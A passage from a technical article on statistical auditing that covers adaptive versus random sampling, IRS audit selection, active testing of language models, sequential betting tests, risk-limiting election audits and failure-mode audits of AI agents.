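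The researchers, some of them IRS staff, used the random-sample audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small test population, since examiners had already checked every return in it. In each simulated year, a selection rule could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns for audit. A statistical model used 500 details from each return to predict how much tax an audit would recover. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so every rule started with two years of random audits.

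Their own rule, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, works like this:

1. Predict how much tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. Turn the predictions into scores, using a setting that controls how strongly the rule favours high predictions.
3. Group returns with similar scores into strata.
4. Draw a stratum with probability proportional to its average score, then a random return from it, and repeat.
5. Weight each result by one over its inclusion probability.

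The rule can also set a minimum probability for every stratum to prevent extreme weights. The researchers compared it with a greedy rule that always audits the returns with the highest predictions, and with a version of the greedy rule that chooses about 10% of its audits at random. The table shows the results over 20 runs. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and spread is the standard deviation between runs, both as a percentage of the true value.

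| Selection rule and estimate | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy, model's estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Greedy with random share, model's estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Greedy with random share, estimate from random share only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest recovery | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
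| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

The greedy rule recovered the most money, but its lead over the other targeted rules was within the study's margin of uncertainty. Its estimate of average underreporting was off by 16.4%, because the model was trained mostly on returns it had already scored as risky and then used to predict the rest. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias. Its second version recovered 3.2 times as much as random auditing, but the spread of its estimates was 1.7 times as large. The small biases of the random samples are probably due to chance, since those estimates are unbiased in theory.

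We can combine bias and spread into one typical error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Adaptive Bin Sampling, the unbiased method, has the largest typical error, at about 31% or 25% depending on the version. The greedy rule's is about 19%, and the model's estimate with a random share has the smallest, about 10%. An agency that wanted the closest estimate would have done best with the model's estimate, even though it is biased.

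Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public uses, and federal guidelines from 2018 called for statistically valid ones. One practical reason to agree is that the researchers could measure the greedy rule's bias only because they already knew the result of every possible audit. A real agency can estimate the spread from its own sample, but it wouldn't know whether the model was off by 6% or 60%. Averaging over several years also reduces random error but doesn't remove a consistent bias.

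### Active testing of language models

AI researchers face a similar problem when people have to grade a model's answers. In *active testing*, a second model, the *surrogate*, predicts which answers are likely to be wrong, and the auditor selects those more often for people to grade. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for large models by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples once instead of retraining it after every new label.

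Their method draws one case at a time without replacement, and the chances can change after each draw. If the auditor will grade M of N cases, the m-th result gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability that the rule gave the chosen case on that draw. With N − m + 1 cases left, a uniform draw has q = 1/(N − m + 1), which makes the weight exactly 1. If the pool is large and a case had twice the uniform chance, its weight is about one half.

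Berrada and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, a model family from 2023, on four tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Targeted sampling reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size.

The method did badly in one case, when a large surrogate guided the testing of the same large model on film reviews. The researchers checked the 45 reviews where the tested model seemed most wrong and found that 75% were mislabelled. Removing those 45 reduced the problem, and removing the worst 136, about two-thirds of which were mislabelled, eliminated it. The problem probably arose because the surrogate agreed with the tested model on those reviews, so they were unlikely to be selected, and any that were selected had both a large apparent error and a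 large weight. A careless expert could distort a transcript audit in the same way. In the A/B example, if an expert wrongly marks one harmless task in B as harmful, the estimate rises by 4.5 percentage points.

Berrada and colleagues also estimated their method's error from a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted results. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error about 94% of the time once the run had at least 100 labels, but the estimates were much less reliable with fewer. An auditor with only 100 readings would have barely enough for this check to work.

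Liu and colleagues found that this kind of weighting no longer beat uniform sampling when models wrote out full answers instead of choosing a label. The surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that were had weights large enough to dominate the estimate.

One solution is to use the surrogate's uncertainty only to form five strata and set quotas, so that every question in a stratum has the same weight. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and its uncertainty is higher the more those answers differ in meaning. On four benchmarks, this approach needed 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average) than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 under uniform sampling.

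On one benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared their quotas with Neyman allocation based on the true variances. At 100 labels, their quotas had 81% of uniform sampling's squared error, while Neyman allocation had 86%. Their quotas can't be better on average, because Neyman allocation is the best possible way to divide labels among those strata, so differences of a few points in these simulations are probably noise. The saving of about a fifth over uniform sampling is consistent enough to be real, but it is modest for an auditor who needs 30 times the budget. These models also got many questions wrong, unlike an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks.

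### Adding cheap AI judgments

An AI judge can read all 10,000 transcripts, and the experts then only have to measure how often it's wrong. If the judge catches a share s of harmful tasks and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the true failure rate is

(share flagged − f) / (s − f)

When failures are rare, the experts have to measure the judge's false-alarm rate, f, very precisely. Suppose the judge flags 1.2% of all tasks, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The failure rate is then (0.012 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01) = 0.25%. But if the judge wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless tasks, the same data would mean that the agent did no harm. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 expert readings of harmless tasks, nearly the whole month's work.

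Choi and colleagues tested the approach where failures were common. Eight models judged one another's answers, in 56 pairs. On the text benchmark, only six pairs needed fewer human labels than simple random sampling for the same precision, and on the image benchmark none did. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging a small Llama model, for which random sampling would need 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as doing without it. A judge that accepts nearly every answer will usually be right about a strong model, even if it rarely notices a mistake. These figures also overstate how useful the judges are, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judges on.

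*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the failure rate from both AI and human judgments. The auditor averages the AI judgments over all the cases, has people check a random sample, and adds the sample's average of the human judgment minus the AI judgment. If the sample is targeted, the auditor weights each difference by one over that case's probability of being sampled.

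The method helps when the judge and the experts disagree less often than the system fails. In the example above, they disagree on about 1% of tasks, but only 0.25% of tasks are harmful, so with 100 randomly chosen expert readings, using the judge raises the standard error from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points. Newer versions of the method adjust how much they rely on the AI judgments, but Choi and colleagues cite findings that estimating this adjustment from a few labels can add a lot of uncertainty.

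The same judge is more useful for sorting tasks into strata. It flags 120 tasks, 20 of them harmful, and misses five harmful tasks among the other 9,880. Neyman allocation would assign 17 readings to the flagged tasks and 83 to the rest, giving a standard error of 0.27 percentage points, about half that of uniform sampling. The auditor would have to guess each stratum's failure rate in advance, so the real gain would probably be smaller. The auditor would also almost certainly find no harmful tasks in the 83 unflagged readings, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for unflagged tasks would still be 3.5%.

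### The risk left after adaptive fuzzing

Inverse-probability weights work for a fixed list of cases. A fuzzing tool generates its inputs as it runs, and nobody knows what chance it had of triggering a bug it never found. Instead, testers who have found no bugs want to estimate the *residual risk*, the probability that the next input triggers one.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies to software testing a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Each part of the program that an input reaches counts as a species. An input that triggers a new bug also reveals a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals a new species is an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that it triggers a new bug. The *Good-Turing estimator* of that upper bound is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. If reviewers sort 100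 random transcripts into kinds of behaviour and six kinds appear only once, there is roughly a 6% chance that the next transcript shows a new kind.

In software, one input can reach hundreds of new parts of the program at once, which inflates the estimate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give a hypothetical example where one unusual input raises the number of parts reached exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimated "probability" of 10.21. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such part, which gives 3 / 100, or 3%.

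They tested both estimates on real programs with purely random fuzzing. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. A tester using the new estimate would have stopped after seven minutes, and one using Good-Turing after almost six hours. Both estimates tend to overstate the chance of finding a bug, since most new code doesn't contain one. In four programs with bugs to find, even the new estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times too high on average.

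These estimates assume that every input comes from the same distribution. In an adaptive search, each discovery makes further discoveries more likely, because the tool builds later inputs from it. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the result *adaptive bias*. The chance of finding a given bug rises during the search, but the estimate still reflects earlier inputs that were less likely to find it. The tool also makes many variants of each saved input, so a rare behaviour soon appears a second time and drops out of the count of behaviours seen once. The paper found that estimates designed for random fuzzing were substantially too low. A tester who relied on them might need to run the search orders of magnitude longer to actually reach the accepted level of risk.

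The available corrections are rough. Lee and Böhme tested three on adaptive searches of eight programs. One counts only behaviours seen exactly once since the tool last saved an input. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 in every program, and by more than 2,000 on average. The other two make a separate estimate for each saved input and combine these estimates according to how often the tool uses each input. Their results were too high, by average factors of about 70 for the original version and 30 for the version that counts inputs. These two are the better choice for an auditor, because an overestimate wastes testing time but an underestimate could lead a company to release unsafe software.

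Some researchers think adaptive bias becomes negligible late in a search, once the number of behaviours seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this. They proposed comparing adaptive and random searches of the same programs, and using artificial programs in which every part is known to be reachable. They note that the bias might also level off or grow again.

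An auditor can avoid the bias of a targeted sample by ending the adaptive search and drawing a fresh random sample from the tasks that the claim covers. If the auditor finds no failures in 300 sampled tasks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate, regardless of how the earlier search chose its cases. Reviewing those 300 tasks uses the same budget as the search.

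## Deciding when to stop and what a pass certifies

So far the auditor has had a fixed number of cases to read. But results arrive one at a time, and an auditor paying for expert hours wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid if the auditor does this, so an adaptive audit needs a different measure of evidence.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

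Suppose the company also claims that its agent handles at least 90% of refunds correctly. The usual test uses a *p-value*, which here is the chance of seeing at least as many failures as the auditor saw if the true success rate were exactly 90%. By convention, the auditor rejects the claim if the p-value is below 0.05.

If the auditor runs 20 tests and looks only at the end, five failures are enough to reject the claim. An agent that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has a 4.3% chance of failing at least five times. If the auditor instead calculates the p-value after every test and stops the first time it falls below 0.05, two failures in the first three tests are enough, as are three in the first eight or four in the first 14. The chance of wrongly rejecting the claim within 20 tests rises to 9.1%.

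Each extra test of the accumulating data raises the chance of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for trials that compare two equally good treatments and test at the 5% level each time.

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
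| Unlimited | 100% |

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 studies with 100 looks each and got almost the same result, 37.6%. The p-value drifts up and down as results come in, so each look is another chance to find it at a low point. An auditor who stops at that point never sees it rise again. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) warns that this is a practical problem for website experiments, where 10,000 observations would be quite common.

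Pocock's remedy is a stricter p-value threshold at each look, 0.0158 for five looks or 0.0106 for ten. He applied it to data from a lymphoma trial in which one drug combination shrank tumours in 34% of patients and another in 53%. At the last of five looks, the p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so he called the difference interesting but inconclusive. The remedy works only if researchers fix the number of looks in advance. Few did at the time, and 22 of 38 cancer trials in his survey had no stopping rule.

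### Betting against the claim

A more flexible method treats the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the 90% claim by backing a specific alternative, here that the agent succeeds only 70% of the time. After each test, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of the result under the alternative, divided by its probability under the claim. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78.

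If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses on average, so the auditor can expect to gain only if the claim is false. Suppose the agent fails tests 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12.

| Tests so far | Failures so far | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 17.9 |
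| 11 | 4 | 13.9 |
| 12 | 5 | 41.8 |

The auditor rejects the claim when the stake reaches 20, which happens at test 12. This threshold keeps the chance of rejecting a true claim to at most 5%, however many times the auditor checks the stake. Suppose the claim is true and the auditor stops on reaching 20. The bets don't favor the auditor on average, so the final stake averages at most 1. Because the stake can't be negative, reaching 20 more than one time in 20 would push that average above 1.

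*Ville's inequality* gives the general rule that if the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Statisticians call a running stake with this guarantee an *e-process*.

The guarantee also holds no matter how the auditor picks the next test, as long as the claim covers every group the auditor might pick from. An agent that succeeds on 95% of easy refunds and 60% of hard ones could truthfully claim 90% overall, but an auditor who tested only hard ones would still reject that claim. So a targeted audit has to test the stronger claim that the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time in each of those groups.

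The auditor must set each bet before seeing its result. After a losing run, they can't go back to a stake of 1, because each fresh start brings its own 5% chance of a false alarm. Reviewers' mistakes can also raise the chance of a false alarm well above 5%. If reviewers record 5% of successes as failures, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 85.5% of the time. The average multiplier is then 1.10, so the bet is no longer fair.

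A badly chosen alternative can make the test miss a false claim, though it doesn't cause false alarms. Suppose the auditor bets on a success rate of 70%. If the agent's true rate is 70%, the stake takes roughly 20 tests to reach 20. If the true rate is 85%, the claim is still false, but the stake tends to shrink because the bet is too extreme. With this bet, the stake tends to grow only if the true rate is below about 81%.

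A test that lets the auditor stop at any time also has somewhat less power to detect real problems. After four failures in ten tests, the stake was still at 17.9, but an ordinary test planned for exactly ten would have rejected the claim (p = 0.013). In Patra and Jha's simulations, an e-process raised false alarms in only 2.2% of studies. But when there was a real effect, the e-process had detected it in only 21% of studies by 200 people per group, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for that size. By 1,000 per group, it had detected the effect in 92%. An auditor who can commit to a sample size should use the ordinary test.

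### Bounds that stay valid after every reading

To get an upper bound on a failure rate, the auditor can run a separate bet against every possible rate and discard a rate once the stake against it reaches 20. The rates that remain form a *confidence sequence*, a range that is updated after each reading. The chance of ever discarding the true rate is at most 5%, no matter how many readings the auditor takes.

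Suppose the experts have read 100 random tasks and found no harm. If the auditor has bet everything on the agent never failing, each clean reading multiplies the stake against a failure rate r by 1 / (1 − r). After all 100, the auditor has ruled out every rate above 3%, the same bound the rule of three gives. But a single harmful task would reduce all the stakes to zero, and no later reading could lower the bound. Spreading the stake evenly over all possible failure rates avoids this but raises the bound after 100 clean readings to 7.3%.

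The same trade-off applies to the claim of fewer than 1 harmful task in 1,000. An auditor who bets that the agent never fails can certify the claim after 2,995 clean readings, the same number as in the ordinary test. If the auditor instead bets on a rate of 1 in 2,000, a harmful task only halves the stake, but certification takes about 6,000 readings even if all are clean. Each harmful task adds about 1,400 more.

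Refuting the claim can take far fewer readings. If the auditor bets on a failure rate of 1 in 100, finding two harmful tasks among 100 read at random raises the stake to about 41.

### Election audits that can end in a full count

Elections are the best-known use of this kind of stopping rule. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials check random paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result.

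*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) contrasts this with earlier methods, which chose a sample large enough to find at least one error if the result was wrong. With hand-marked ballots, people and machines will nearly always disagree about a few marks, so a large sample will find errors even when the right candidate won. The older methods gave officials no sound way to decide whether those errors justified a full count. Hall and colleagues ran four pilot audits in three California counties in 2008, the first to use risk-limiting methods on real elections before officials certified the results. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 15 US states required or authorised such audits by 2023.

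The simplest version works like the bet on refunds. Suppose the reported winner got 55% of the vote in a two-candidate race. The auditor bets against a tie. Each random ballot for the winner multiplies the stake by 0.55 / 0.5 = 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the reported count is right, the stake takes about 600 ballots to grow 20-fold. If the winner got only 51%, it takes about 15,000, because the required sample grows with the square of 1/margin.

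Auditors need far fewer ballots if they can compare each one with the machine's record of it. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) puts the number at around 1,200 for a margin of one percentage point and a 5% risk limit. The simple bet would need about 60,000. The machine records act as predictions that auditors don't have to trust, because the comparison shows how often they are wrong.

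Both kinds of audit depend on a *ballot manifest*, a list of how many ballots are in each batch. An error in the list about as large as the winning margin can invalidate the audit, so careful officials handle every ballot to make the list. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this takes 95% to 99% of total audit time in large states with moderate margins. They propose instead weighing or measuring stacks of ballots and hand-counting a random selection of batches. In their model, this would make a comparison audit in California about 438 times faster for a 3-point margin.

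Ek and colleagues made the bets adaptive while still drawing ballots at random. In an instant-runoff election, voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer that candidate's votes until one candidate is left. With four candidates, 18 orders of elimination would give a different winner, and the audit has to rule out all of them. The auditor can rule out an order by refuting any one of the conditions it requires, such as candidate A beating candidate B on first choices. The method starts by dividing the stake among bets against these conditions, then shifts it toward the bets that have done best so far.

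The agent's auditor could do the equivalent of a full count by reading all 10,000 transcripts, but the company can't afford that. If the stake hasn't reached the threshold after 100 transcripts, the company has to treat the claim as unproven.

### Financial audits guided by AI predictions

Shekhar and colleagues extended risk-limiting audits to company accounts in 2023. They aim for an interval of a chosen width that contains the misstated share of the total recorded value, because a financial audit has no winner to confirm. The auditor bets against every possible share and stops once the range of shares not ruled out is narrow enough. If the evidence stays weak, the auditor keeps checking transactions, potentially all of them.

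An AI system's predictions can influence which transactions the auditor checks without biasing the estimate, because the auditor divides each result by that transaction's chance of selection. Suppose three transactions make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the recorded value. The third is entirely false and the others are correct, so the misstated share is 20%.

| Selection rule | Chance of drawing the third | Weighted result if drawn | Average result |
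|---|---|---|---|
| AI system suspects the third | 50% | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| In proportion to recorded value | 20% | 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 | 0.2 |
| AI system suspects the other two | 10% | 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 | 0.2 |

Each estimate is correct on average, so a bet against the true share stays fair. If the predictions are bad, it takes more checks to make the interval narrow enough.

But the auditor has to know how large a weighted result could be. If the auditor sizes a bet for results of at most 0.4 and a result of 2 turns up, the stake could fall below zero, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. Shekhar and colleagues therefore let predictions guide the sampling only when the auditor knows how far off the predictions can be. In one simulation where every prediction was within 10% of the truth, this method needed fewer checks than sampling by recorded value alone.

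Even someone who already knew about every error would need to select transactions at random to convince a sceptic. If that person chose which transactions to reveal, the sceptic would have no reason to believe anything about the rest, so the person would have to keep revealing transactions until those left were too small a share of the accounts to matter.

### Sequential audits of AI systems

*CELEUS* (2026) applies similar methods to language models. Like prediction-powered inference, it combines provisional scores for the ungraded answers with weighted corrections from the graded ones. In tests, it reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than the comparison methods. The paper also identifies a gap in the guarantee of Cer-Eval, a leading earlier method, because Cer-Eval uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval.

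*CELEUS* separates a system's performance on a fixed pool of cases from its performance in general. For a claim about general performance, it widens the interval on each side by

√(ln(2/α₂) / (2N))

where N is the size of the pool and α₂ is the part of the permitted error set aside for this step. With 10,000 tasks and α₂ = 2.5%, this adds 1.5 percentage points. That is 15 times the company's limit of 0.1%, and reading more of the tasks doesn't reduce it. The formula is reasonable for a benchmark score but far too loose for rare harms.

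Auditors can also bet on whether a system treats two groups differently. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, test whether a model gives both groups the same average score. The auditor takes one person from each group and multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (first score − second score)

where the auditor sets λ from earlier results. With scores of 0.8 and 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the stake grows by 15%. The number of pairs needed grows roughly with one over the square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many. The method can keep running when the developer retrains the model, which makes it useful for detecting changes after release.

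Chugg and colleagues also offer a last resort for an auditor who runs out of budget. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects the claim if the stake is at least U × 20. With a stake of 8, the chance of rejection is 40%. The overall chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. The auditor can do this only once, and may find it hard to defend a verdict that depended on a random number.

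*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a system's outputs. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González Lara, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test of whether software stays within its promised limit. The test cut the number of outputs needed to detect violations from 50,000 to a few hundred. It also detected violations in a common method of private model training in less than one training run, while earlier audits needed a full run.

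### Two hypotheses about the same audit

These audits all test a quantity that the auditor has defined in advance. An adaptive search for failure modes is harder to interpret, because the auditor decides along the way which groups to suspect. Zhou and colleagues handle this by testing two hypotheses at once:

- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. Every group that makes up at least a share ε of the cases has a success rate of at least q.
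- The *auditor's null* is that this auditor will find a failure mode. By test m at the latest, the auditor starts choosing only groups with success rates below q, and continues to do so.

A *null* is a hypothesis that a test is designed to reject. The system fails the audit if the auditor rejects the model's null and passes if the auditor rejects the auditor's null. The number m is the planned search budget.

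| Situation | Model's null | Auditor's null | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure mode exists | True | False | Pass |
| A failure mode exists, and the auditor settles on it by test m | False | True | Fail |
| A failure mode exists, but the auditor doesn't settle on it by test m | False | False | Pass or fail |

Because the two nulls can't both be true, the auditor can run a bet against each, stop when either stake reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null.

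In the last row of the table, a flawed system can pass without any statistical error. Zhou and colleagues prove that this possibility disappears as m grows without limit, provided the auditor is sure to settle on a failure mode eventually if one exists. In that limit, a pass means there is no failure mode. Many strategies qualify in theory, such as sampling at random and then training a model to predict failures from the results. But the theorem assumes an unlimited budget. With 100 random readings, the auditor would see only about five tasks from a group that makes up 5% of the work.

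They also prove that nobody can reliably certify a pass before test m. Suppose m is 40 and two auditors choose the same healthy groups for the first 39 tests. At test 40, one auditor moves to a failure mode and stays there, while the other never does. Nothing in the first 39 results distinguishes the two cases, so a rule that often passed systems early would be just as likely to pass one whose failure mode the auditor was about to find. The chance of a correct pass before test m therefore can't be higher than the permitted chance of a wrong one.

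From test m onward, the auditor can bet that the chosen groups are healthy. Suppose the required success rate is 90% and the auditor bets on 97%. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.97 / 0.9 ≈ 1.08, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3. The stake reaches 20 after 40 successes in a row, so with m = 40 the earliest possible pass comes at test 79. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by about 16. By comparison, three failures in a row would have been enough to fail the system in the earlier bet against the 90% claim.

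Even then, a pass is evidence only that at some point from test m onward the auditor chose a group that met the required level. Concluding anything broader requires assuming that, if there had been a failure mode, the auditor would have been testing one by then.

### How the method performed

An auditor usually needs some tests to learn where a system is weak, and these use up the stake. After 20 successes, the bet on 70% has shrunk from 1 to 0.007. Zhou and colleagues address this by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times. If the auditor had reserved 5% of the stake for a bet starting at test 21, that part would still be worth 0.05. Their method also lets the auditor update the alternative from the results so far, which avoids betting on 70% when the true rate is 85%.

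The first test of these methods used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The required accuracy was 85%, and a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of the questions. In the flawed systems, accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% in the worst case and 60–77% in the mildest. The adaptive auditor trained small neural networks to predict accuracy from the text of each question. It chose questions from the group with the lowest predicted accuracy, or used an upper-confidence-bound rule to explore if no group's prediction was low enough.

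In 100 simulated audits of each system, the adaptive auditor detected failure modes much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. It did best with both refinements, the staggered bets and the updated alternative. An auditor who knew the failure mode in advance could refute the claim in as few as 15 to 25 tests. Changing m from 40 to 10 or 70 made little difference to the comparison.

The auditors with fixed plans often passed flawed systems. One of them sampled evenly across subjects and education levels, so most of its questions came from groups that met the standard. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes were mathematically correct, but that people could mistake them for evidence that the system was robust.

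The second test used real errors. A hospital's AI system had extracted information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. Human experts had checked all 28 categories in every note, making 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Eleven categories fell below the required 83%.

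The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often without being told which they were. The correlation between a category's accuracy rank and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. Again, only an auditor that already knew some of the weak categories detected the problem more often than the version with both refinements. An auditor that sampled all 28 categories evenly would see about 88% agreement, which is above the requirement, so the evidence would gradually build toward a pass.

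The search was fairly easy because the weak categories made up 39% of all comparisons. A single category makes up only 3.6%, below the 5% minimum for a failure mode. So if the system had been bad only at identifying high-priority patients, it could have satisfied the model's null hypothesis while still failing at one of its more important tasks.

### A failure counts whoever finds it

The bet against the model's null is valid however the auditor chose the groups. The same results can refute the claim whether the auditor is an expert, a lucky guesser or a hostile competitor, provided that the group is large enough and the auditor draws cases from it at random. An auditor who writes test cases instead of drawing them from real use may not meet those conditions. Zhou and colleagues warn that a failure mode found this way may be rarer in practice than ε.

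What a pass certifies depends on how well the auditor searched, so a quick pass can be a sign of a weak auditor. In the simulations with no failure mode, the more adaptive auditors needed substantially more tests to pass the system because they were better at finding its weaker groups.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger m for high-risk uses and for rarer failure modes. Alternatively, the auditor can set m to the number of cases a typical user would try, but a pass then suggests only that such a user is unlikely to find a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring an auditor's skill to future work. A company could estimate this skill roughly by planting failure modes of known size in a copy of the agent and counting how many the auditor finds within the same budget.

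## When adaptive choice cannot beat random sampling

Finding a harmful refund helps an auditor choose the next task only if it gives reason to suspect some unread tasks more than others. If harmful tasks follow no pattern, the results so far give no such reason, and even the best rule for choosing tasks does no better than random sampling.

### Failures with no pattern

Suppose 5 of 1,000 tasks are harmful, and any five tasks are equally likely to be the harmful ones. An auditor who picks 100 tasks in advance misses all five with probability

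(900/1,000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × (897/997) × (896/996) ≈ 0.59

and so catches at least one with probability 41%. It makes no difference which 100 tasks the auditor picks.

An adaptive rule also has a 41% chance of finding a failure. Until the auditor finds one, every result is clean, so the rule can follow only one path through the tasks. The auditor could write out that path in advance as a list of 100 tasks. The audit catches a failure only if the list contains one, and the chance of that is 41% for any list of 100 tasks. If the rule uses random numbers, the same argument applies to each set of numbers it might draw.

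Finding one failure doesn't help the auditor find the others. Suppose five of 1,000 tasks are harmful, and the auditor finds the first on the 30th reading. The other four are equally likely to be anywhere among the 970 unread tasks, so the next reading has a 4 in 970 chance of finding one, whichever task the auditor picks. An auditor who reads 100 tasks will therefore find half a failure on average under any rule for choosing them.

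### Failures placed by an opponent

Now suppose an opponent chooses which five tasks will be harmful, knowing the audit rule but not the random numbers the auditor will draw. If the rule is deterministic, the opponent can work out which 100 tasks the auditor would read if every result were clean, and put the failures among the other 900. The audit then finds none of them. An adaptive rule does no better than a fixed list here, because the auditor never sees a failure that would change which tasks it reads next. Uniform sampling still has a 41% chance of finding at least one failure, wherever they are.

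When failures have no pattern, every rule has at most a 41% chance, averaged over all possible placements, so at least one placement must give any given rule 41% or less. Uniform sampling gives 41% for every placement, so no rule has a better worst case. Game theory calls such a rule *minimax*.

This guarantee requires a draw that makes every set of 100 tasks equally likely. Giving each task the same chance of selection isn't enough. Suppose the auditor divides the tasks into ten known blocks of 100 and reads one block at random. Each task still has a 10% chance of selection, but an opponent who puts all five failures in one block gets caught only 10% of the time. An auditor who uses 50 readings on a predictable list and draws the other 50 at random from the remaining tasks has a 24% chance of finding a failure in the worst case.

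The argument assumes that every failure does the same damage and benefits the opponent equally. If failures on some tasks would do more damage or benefit the opponent more, the auditor should check those tasks more often.

Random sampling also makes estimates more reliable in the worst case. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, give an example that amounts to estimating a lender's approval rate for a group of applicants to within 25 percentage points. Suppose a deterministic auditor asks about half the group, and the lender's model rejects all of them. The approval rate for the whole group could be 0%, if the model also rejects everyone else, or 50%, if it approves everyone else. Any estimate is off by at least 25 points in one of these cases. With random sampling, 24 questions are enough to come within 25 points at least 90% of the time, whether the group has 1,000 applicants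 or a million.

### When one answer settles many others

Adaptive choice can be far better than random sampling when the system follows a simple rule. Suppose a model approves every refund request below some cutoff and refuses every request above it, and an auditor wants to know what share of requests it approves. The auditor ranks the requests by amount and tests the middle one. If the model approves it, the model also approves everything smaller, so the cutoff must be in the upper half. The auditor then tests the middle of that half, and so on. This method, called *binary search*, halves the remaining range with each test.

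| Largest error allowed | Binary search | Evenly spaced tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 6 | 49 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 points | 9 | 499 | 250,000 |
| 0.01 points | 13 | 4,999 | 25 million |

Binary search and evenly spaced tests guarantee the stated error, while for random tests it is only the standard error when the model approves half the requests. The number of tests grows with log(1/error) for binary search, with 1/error for evenly spaced tests, and with 1/error² for random tests. At an error of one percentage point, most of the saving over random testing comes from knowing that there is a single cutoff, since a fixed plan of 49 evenly spaced tests can use that knowledge too.

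Binary search is also fragile. If the model makes an exception for one employee's friends, the auditor will probably never see it. If a reviewer misreads 5% of results, there is a 26% chance of at least one misreading in six tests, which can send the search into the wrong half.

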